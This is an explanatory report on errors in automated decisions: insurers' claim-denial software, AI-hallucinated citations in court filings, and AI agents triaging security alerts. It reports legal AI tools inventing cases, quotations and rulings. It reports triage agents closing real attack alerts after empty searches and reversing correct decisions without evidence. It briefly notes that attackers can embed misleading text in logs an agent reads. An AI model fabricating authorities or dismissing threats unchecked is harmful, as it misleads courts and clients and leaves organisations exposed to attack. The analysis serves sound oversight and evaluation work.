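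Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. The company declined to answer more detailed questions. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

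Muney's defence depends on the list being right for nearly everyone. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. If he had stopped after the first appeal, Cigna would have counted the denial as correct in its statistics.

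His case does not show how often PxDx was wrong, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. It is still troubling that PxDx made small denials worthwhile for Cigna without making them easier to appeal. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had previously paid every claim for the test without review. Officials expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

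Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, people would appeal 15,000 of 300,000 denials, and the other 285,000 would not be reviewed again. Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns larger sums and sicker patients. The software estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, based on the experience of similar patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The plaintiffs, including the estates of patients who died, allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

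Their complaint, filed in November 2023, put the software's error rate at 90% because patients won more than 90% of appeals. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the reversals amount to about 0.18% of denials, and the 90% figure has the same flaw as the 80% in the example above. An *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is strong evidence of a change in practice, but some of the extra denials may have been correct.

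Federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether those staff and physicians made them.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents relevant to that question. They cover how the company developed and used the tool, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board did. The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage.

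The court is still some way from deciding the case. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August, the plaintiffs' lawyers were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). That dispute concerned damages based on the premiums members had paid and had little to do with the software's accuracy.

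### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 the federal government brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed permission before treating a patient. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. It applies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Private technology companies do both kinds of review.

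The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, allows software to approve requests but not to deny them on its own. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. This protects patients from wrong denials, while Medicare pays for wrong approvals. A vendor can also dismiss a request for missing or invalid information without reviewing medical need.

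CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how the vendors earn money. For each refusal of an advance request that stands, CMS starts with what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area. It subtracts a discount for denials that would have happened anyway, pays the vendor 25% of the remainder, and adjusts the payment for quality. With typical spending of $1,000 and a 10% discount, the payment is:

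$$\$1{,}000 \times 0.90 \times 0.25 = \$225$$

The lowest quality score reduces the vendor's $225 payment by 10%, to $202.50. The vendor gets nothing, or has to return the money, if a doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS argues that these terms discourage bad denials, especially because vendors must handle unlimited resubmissions at their own expense. The terms help when a doctor persists, but if the patient gives up, the vendor earns the same $225 whether the treatment was useless or badly needed.

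Patients who are refused treatment in advance can easily give up, because they cannot immediately use the formal Medicare appeals process. The doctor can resubmit the request or ask to speak to a reviewing clinician, but formal appeal rights begin only after the doctor provides the treatment, bills for it and receives a denial. Someone must therefore risk paying for the treatment first, and a patient who goes without it has no denied claim to appeal. CMS audits vendors' decisions and can remove a vendor that is often wrong. These audits are a better safeguard than appeals because they can cover refusals that nobody contested.

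Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. They found that patients received steroid injections 15% less often than expected and the other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was largest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, noted that treatments outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes a general fall in care an unlikely explanation. The data also included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

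Neprash said the study could not yet establish whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall in treatment also does not measure how many denials were wrong, because some doctors may have stopped requesting approval and some patients may still have been waiting for a decision.

Delays were common early on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the programme, sued for CMS's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. They include a request that went unanswered for 83 days, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. By contrast, Innovaccer, which also sells coding software to hospitals, told CMS that it would approve every request until its system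 was ready.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and other failures. It told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions. New Jersey's vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The letters do not show how many patients lost care they needed.

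WISeR's future is uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating the programme before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already backed a ban on funding the programme. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

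### Laws that require a clinician to decide

WISeR's rule on denials resembles laws that several US states have passed. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The law also forbids insurers to use tools that base their findings solely on data about groups of patients, a provision aimed at predictions like nH Predict's.

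SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. If former employees described PxDx accurately, its doctors never saw the file and so could not have met that standard. Before the law, Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state rules.

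Under SB 1120, a doctor could still open the file, glance at the software's recommendation and agree, because the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one person can sign. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 addresses part of this problem. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This describes a real decision better, but an outsider would still struggle to prove that a doctor who agreed with the software had not thought independently. The documents on training, pay and discipline that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce are probably better evidence than the doctor's signature.

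State laws also leave large gaps. They generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly. Federal law largely overrides them for Medicare Advantage, which separately requires a qualified professional to review medical denials. An insurer may also argue that it refused a claim because of a missing document or a wrong code, without making a medical decision.

SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and improve their accuracy. It does not specifically require them to re-examine denials that nobody appealed. An insurer could base its review entirely on the 50 appeals in the earlier example, without checking the other 9,950 files.

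## Legal drafting: how false citations and unread filings reach court

A patient who receives a wrong denial may be the only person with a reason to question it. False claims in a court filing should be easier to catch, because an opponent has a strong reason to attack the filing and a judge has to rule on it. But invented cases still get past several lawyers, often because each believes someone else has opened the cited case.

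### From prompt to filing

An associate at a law firm might ask an AI tool for an argument that a court should freeze a company's assets, and receive several pages with a dozen citations. The associate assumes a legal research product cites real cases, and opens only one or two of them. A partner edits the draft for strategy and style, assuming the associate has read the cases. If the court is in another state, its rules may require a local lawyer, who signs the filing because the partner is experienced. The opponent concentrates on answering the argument, and the judge's clerk expects the opponent to have mentioned anything odd.

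These assumptions are much less safe when the draft comes before the research, even with tools from established legal publishers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Extra reviewers help only if they check the citations themselves. Suppose a firm's drafts contain 1,000 false citations, and each of two lawyers catches 90% of the false ones they check. If both check every citation independently, about 10 false citations reach court. If the second lawyer relies on the first instead of checking, 100 do. If each relies on the other and neither checks, all 1,000 do.

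Even legal databases can end up containing fake cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. As a warning, he attached the text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US research services, both initially added the full text, with links to other fake cases. Both removed it within days and now put a notice on decisions that discuss invented citations.

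### Four kinds of error

A case that does not exist is the easiest error to find, but a failed lookup does not prove that AI invented the case, because people also mistype volume and page numbers. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6% of citations were defective each year, including the years before generative AI. They argue that a hallucinated citation looks the same as a human mistake.

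A lookup that only confirms a case exists will miss an invented quotation attributed to it. To find one, the checker also has to open the opinion and search for the quoted words, which is quick if the opinion is available.

Noticing that a real case does not support the point takes more skill than checking that the case exists. For example, a judge may have allowed a claim to go ahead without deciding that it was right, and a brief may then cite the ruling as if the claim had won. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should look for such mismatches. Whether a case supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case.

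A brief can also harm the client even when all its citations are sound. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Opposing counsel will tell the judge about a fake case, but will keep quiet about a needless concession and use it.

Correcting an error that is easy to find can leave in place one that is harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. The corrected brief would pass a search for invented quotations and still mislead the judge.

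### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the US, had more safeguards than most firms. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion asked for some relief *ex parte*, meaning before the court had heard from the other side. A week later the partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, learned that the motion contained errors, which opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner had spotted.

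In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and tracked who had done so. In the training, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required an independent check of every citation. The firm's separate process for reviewing citations missed the AI errors, as well as others that seem to have been at least partly human.

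The letter lists 42 corrected passages, 21 of them in the motion and the rest in other documents from the same case. Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, put the total at roughly 40. Sullivan & Cromwell, rather than opposing counsel, found the errors in the other documents when it re-read its filings, and it did not believe AI had caused them.

Many of the corrections keep the same case but change a page number, a quotation or the description of a ruling, so checking that each case existed would not have caught these errors. The motion had quoted one court as saying that the defendants' conduct "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction replaced this with other words from the decision. The firm had described another ruling as granting discovery, and the correction says the court found that a subpoena had been properly served.

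The firm also deleted a passage that quoted the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis". This error was more serious than a wrong page number because it concerned the power the firm was asking the court to use. If the judge had acted before opposing counsel at Boies Schiller read the motion, they could not have objected in time.

The letter does not say who drafted the motion, which tool they used or what the second review involved. Reviewers may have skipped the citations, or they may have checked them and missed the problems, and these failures would need different remedies. The firm could show that its lawyers had completed their training, but the letter mentions no record that anyone had opened each case cited in the motion.

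Boies Schiller had made its own AI errors in a filing the year before, and later failed to catch AI errors in a co-counsel's filing in a different case, according to a newsletter by the legal writer David Lat quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026).

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

Opposing counsel also missed false citations in a Mississippi contract dispute, in which Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. In November 2025 the city's lawyers filed two documents that cited four invented cases in total, and Withers's lawyers filed one that cited two. The judge discovered the problem when the court could not find the cases, according to the *Sanctions Order* of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Withers's side had answered a motion without noticing that it relied on an invented case.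 All four lawyers said they had not known about the fake cases until the court raised them in December.

Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the filings and a local lawyer who also signed them. Kathryn Williams, who drafted the city's filings, had used research software that her firm had acquired about three months earlier. She told the court that the software was designed for the places where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, but she had not done so. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted for Withers, had used a program named First Drafts for about six months. Her firm had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her.

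The local lawyers did not know that their colleagues were using AI. Shauncey Ridgeway had discussed the substance of the filings with Wilson but had not checked the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams put his signature on earlier filings that he had not read, so she did the same with these. The judge described the case as an example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

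Williams pointed out that her legal arguments were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this. A correct argument may limit the harm to the outcome, but the court and the opponent still lose time looking for cases that do not exist, and the lawyer cannot know whether the next invented case will also happen to match the law.

These failures also hurt the clients. The judge cancelled a trial set for March 2026 and removed all four lawyers from the case in June, so both sides had to find new ones. She also fined the lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each. In April, a Louisiana bankruptcy court sanctioned Wilson for two more filings with invented authorities, which she had submitted about two months after apologising in Mississippi.

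### What the Charlotin database counts

The best-known count of such cases is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers many countries, but its US coverage is especially strong because American court records are easier to get.

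The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. The material is usually a fake case, but it can be a false quotation, a misrepresented ruling or outdated law. The database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not discuss.

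Of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026, about 60% involved self-represented people and 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. By November, more than 800 cases worldwide involved licensed lawyers. These shares do not show which group is more careless with AI, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with it.

The same gap prevents anyone from working out an overall error rate:

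$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{AI-assisted filings with false material}}{\text{all AI-assisted filings}}$$

Charlotin's database had logged 1,390 cases for 2026 by late November. That would be about 1.4% of AI-assisted filings if there were 100,000 of them, and about 0.03% if there were 5 million. Both percentages would be too low, because the database includes only errors that a court caught and wrote about.

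The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 logged so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the problem is smaller than the attention suggests: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Better tools probably helped, but court decisions lag behind current filings. The judge in the Withers case, for example, ruled seven months after the first bad filing. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a problem that no longer surprises them.

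Sobel, Liu and Park found no spike in invalid citations, which fits Charlotin's view but is weaker evidence than it appears. If a sample had 10 million citations and a 6% defect rate, 600,000 would be defective, and another 6,000 invented by AI would raise the rate to only 6.06%. The study's data also end in 2025, while about 60% of the cases in Charlotin's database come from 2026.

Counts of these cases in Britain vary with the method. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The barrister Matthew Lee's UK tracker reached 100 cases in October,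 but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

### Tests of legal AI tools

Controlled tests can measure an error rate because the researchers know how many answers they collected. The most quoted result is from *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), which found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That result usefully corrected the companies' marketing, but it describes early products and should not be used to judge current ones. More recent tests mostly cover general chatbots and research prototypes, so they do not directly update it.

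Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They modelled the prompts on documents that had got people into trouble in court. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

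The result is a good reason not to assume that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last, although OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 and later models may well do better. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives reviewers more work.

A low error rate per citation can still spoil a large share of briefs. If a model invents each citation with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with $n$ citations contains at least one fake is:

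$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. Real errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would make the share of affected briefs lower.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found a similar effect in systems that retrieve legal texts before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They tested eight research-built systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system, which used GPT-5, only 1.5% of the individual claims about data protection law were unsupported or wrong. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one bad claim. On the civil code, 8% of its answers had at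 least one. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, made such errors in nearly half of their answers on one of the two question sets.

These figures need some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. By the paper's definitions, this measure should never exceed the broader one, which includes those claims, but for some systems it does. The paper's finding on false premises is still relevant. The systems did badly on manually written questions that contained a wrong assumption about the law, and a lawyer looking for support for a client's position can easily ask such a question.

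Tests with people better show what happens when someone reads the output. Researchers led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning randomly assigned 127 law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI, a RAG tool for lawyers, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools substantially improved work quality in four of the six tasks, according to LawNext (2025). Productivity rose by 38% to 140% in five tasks, and students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but added hallucinations.

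This study is the best evidence that a legal AI tool can speed up work without adding false material. However, the students knew they were in a study, and a tired associate may check less. The reasoning model dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

Four University of Minnesota law professors, including Schwarcz, ran another trial to test whether AI weakens legal reasoning. About 100 students worked through source materials, applied the law to a client's problem and revised a memo, and one group used AI at key stages, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Those who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it, as Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* That is mildly encouraging for human review, since a lawyer who understands the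 law is better able to notice a misused case. The trial covered a short sequence of tasks, so it cannot show the effects of relying on AI for years.

AI agents still have trouble producing complete legal work that needs no correction. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark grades agents' work on legal tasks against a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis' version, described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), has 120 private tasks and counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every requirement. Vals AI (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% on a different version in November, ranking it 37th. When an agent must meet every requirement to pass a task, scores can be very low even if much of the work is good. An agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time would pass a task with 30 requirements only about 4% of the time, if its failures were independent. A lawyer might find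 that draft useful, but would need to find the three or so errors in it.

### Signing in bulk before generative AI

Lawyers were signing documents they had barely read long before chatbots existed. US debt collectors file huge numbers of nearly identical lawsuits, and many defendants never respond. The New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler used software and non-lawyer staff to prepare its complaints. One of its lawyers spent about four seconds on the complaint against Daniel Bock before approving it, a pace that would allow one person to approve 900 lawsuits in an hour.

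Bock sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that bans false or misleading statements by debt collectors. Courts had already held that a collection letter from a lawyer is misleading if no lawyer was meaningfully involved, because the letter implies that a lawyer has considered the debt. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), Judge Kevin McNulty applied this "meaningful involvement" test to a lawsuit. A lawyer's signature on a complaint implies that the lawyer has read it, made reasonable enquiries and judged that the claim has a proper basis. McNulty ruled that the four-second review did not meet that standard.

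Under this test, a complaint can be misleading even if the debt is real and every figure is correct, because the signature indicates to the defendant that a lawyer has exercised judgement. Software may be very good at checking names, dates and balances, but the test concerns what the lawyer did, so accurate output does not satisfy it.

A federal appeals court set the ruling aside in 2016 without deciding whether four seconds was enough, so it is not a firm precedent. The Supreme Court had just clarified what harm a person must suffer to sue, and the appeals court wanted McNulty to consider whether Bock had suffered such harm. McNulty found in 2017 that Bock could sue. In a separate 2016 action, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that the firm's lawyers usually spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two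 of its partners agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

Mortgage companies had a similar problem with foreclosures, and it became a national scandal in 2010. In many US states a lender must go to court to take a home, and it can often prove its case with an affidavit, a sworn written statement by someone who claims to know the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of what they said. That is about one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. The practice became known as "robo-signing".

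Many of the borrowers had fallen behind, so an unread affidavit was not necessarily false. But a judge could not tell a correct affidavit from one with the wrong balance or the wrong lender, because both carried the same oath. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. By then, many families had lost their homes in cases where neither the person who signed the affidavit nor the judge had looked at the loan file.

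## Security operations: missed attacks and harmful automatic responses

If an AI agent that handles security alerts closes one that came from a real attack, the alert leaves the queue and the security team may not find out for months, while the attacker carries on. If the agent responds to a harmless alert by isolating a server or deleting a file, staff notice when something stops working, and the damage can spread to every system that depends on that server or file. An agent that acts on weaker evidence misses fewer attacks but interrupts more legitimate work.

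### From alert to verdict

An alert usually names the detection rule that fired, the time, and the machines or accounts involved, which is rarely enough to tell whether an attack took place. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, describe many alerts as "benign triggers", meaning that the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, quote a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

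The agent therefore has to gather context, mostly by searching logs. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, traces an agent's work on a real alert at a university SOC in November 2025. A computer on the network had contacted an address that a detection rule linked to a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control. The agent found the connection in the network logs and looked up the address and its domain name on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.

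To find out whose computer it was, the agent then searched a second set of logs for the computer's internal address, used the record of temporary address assignments to match that address to a device, and looked up the device's owner. It reported that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

An analyst can correct the agent's mistakes on alerts that it escalates, but an alert that the agent closes may get no further attention unless the team audits closed alerts. The logs remain, so someone could reopen the case, but usually nobody has a reason to.

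Attackers can also write some of what the agent reads, such as file names, web requests and emails, and can include text designed to mislead it. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, who repeatedly raised such attacks without being asked about them. Medical coding software rarely has this problem with clinical notes.

### Why most flagged alerts are harmless

Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even an accurate agent flags mostly harmless activity. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Its agent has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of attacks, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it closes 98% of harmless alerts. On an average day:

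| | Flagged | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All alerts | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged alert is a real attack is:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4.5\%$$

The agent also misses one attack every two days on average.

People often get such estimates badly wrong because they overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this point to the systems that raise alerts. He imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms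 would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn quickly to ignore such a system.

A triage agent has the same problem at the next step. Detection rules have already filtered the logs, so attacks are more common among alerts than among raw records, but they are still rare.

This makes overall accuracy a nearly useless measure. The agent in the example is right about 98% of the time, but an agent that closed every alert without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no attacks. The accuracy of the agent's closures is an equally poor measure. Because 99.995% of them are correct, an analyst who reopened 1,000 at random would probably find no attacks.

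The agent still saves a great deal of work. The median investigation time in Prophet Security's survey was 45 minutes. At that rate, investigating 209 flagged alerts would take about 157 hours, or 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts, while investigating all 10,000 would take more than 900 analysts. Raising specificity to 99% would reduce the flagged alerts to about 109 a day, of which nearly 9% would be real. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 99% would barely change the number of flags, but the SOC would miss one attack every ten days instead of every two.

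Few SOCs can know their base rate precisely, since nobody investigates every alert. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates that put false positives from 40–45% of alerts to nearly 99%. If 1% of the 10,000 alerts were real attacks, the same agent would flag about 293, and 32% of the flags would be correct. But it would miss five attacks a day, so the SOC would be in more danger even though a much larger share of its flags would be correct.

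The 95% average can also hide a systematic error. If the agent always misreads one kind of attack, an attacker who discovers this can use that method every time.

### How accurate current agents are

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from their employer, Amazon Web Services. They used patterns from past incidents to stage 794 cases in cloud accounts, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless. The agent flagged 97.1% of the attacks and closed 73.4% of the harmless cases, although the paper's breakdown by type of attack implies closer to 69%. For comparison, Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts under time pressure detect 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from records of daily operations, so they do not show how people would have done on the same cases.

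Tsegai and colleagues compared five common agent designs. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network, including a staged attack, and gave every design the same 1,247 alerts, search tools and model (GPT-4.1). The attack produced 225 of the alerts. The best design was also the simplest, making at most three searches before a decision, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst closed 70.2%.

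The researchers then used the same model and tools to build their own system, AIDA, which closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert.

These results are easier to compare in the hypothetical SOC with 10,000 alerts and 10 attacks a day:

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless alerts closed | Flags a day | Flags that are real | Attacks missed a day |
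|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest design, Tsegai and colleagues | 59.6% | 99.9% | 16 | 38% | 4.0 |
| AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues | 96.9% | 98.8% | 127 | 7.6% | 0.3 |
| Amazon's agent, Begimher and colleagues | 97.1% | 73.4% | 2,667 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Analysts, middle of Amazon's estimate | 87.5% | 75% | 2,506 | 0.3% | 1.3 |

The simplest design would look best to the analysts who receive its flags, because more than a third of those flags would point to real attacks, but it would miss four attacks a day. Amazon's agent would miss very few attacks but send far more alerts than most teams could investigate.

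The gap between AIDA and Amazon's agent probably reflects differences between the tests as much as differences between the systems. About 96% of the harmless alerts in the AIDA test came from three rules, covering successful email logins, encrypted connections and generic network events. Amazon's harmless cases were designed to look like attacks. A real SOC receives both kinds, so a buyer would need to measure specificity on its own alerts.

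The AIDA test also covered a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a website for weaknesses. A single scan sets off many alerts, so closing some of them would not necessarily hide the attack. AIDA missed four of the other five alerts, including one in which the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but a security team would care more about missing that privilege gain than about missing another website scan.

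GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and newer models might do much better in the same designs. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1 when running AIDA on 300 alerts, while several larger open models did far worse.

### How agents come to close real attacks

One of the five designs chose each search based on the previous result. It closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. None of the five designs checked which was the case.

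The habit is hard to notice because it is usually right. Across the five designs, agents closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after empty searches, so they were right about 82% of the time. In a SOC where only one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the same habit would almost always be right, and a manager looking at overall results would have little reason to correct it.

In one design, having the agent review its first decisions made them worse overall. It changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 that had been wrong and making 79 wrong that had been right. It made most of these changes without any new evidence. The agents also did little extra searching before closing an alert, although nobody else was likely to check that decision.

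AIDA splits the work among several components. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another looks for gaps without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The system may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The debate between components may matter less than the design suggests. On the set of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering component alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. The other components mainly cut false alarms, from five to one. This suggests that the gain in sensitivity came mostly from better instructions about searching and empty results, which other teams could easily copy. Tsegai and colleagues had refined those instructions on other alerts from the same four days,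 so some of the gain may not carry over. But AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a different simulated scenario. In the one it missed, a search returned only the original alert, and all the components relied on that incomplete evidence.

### Analysts working with agents

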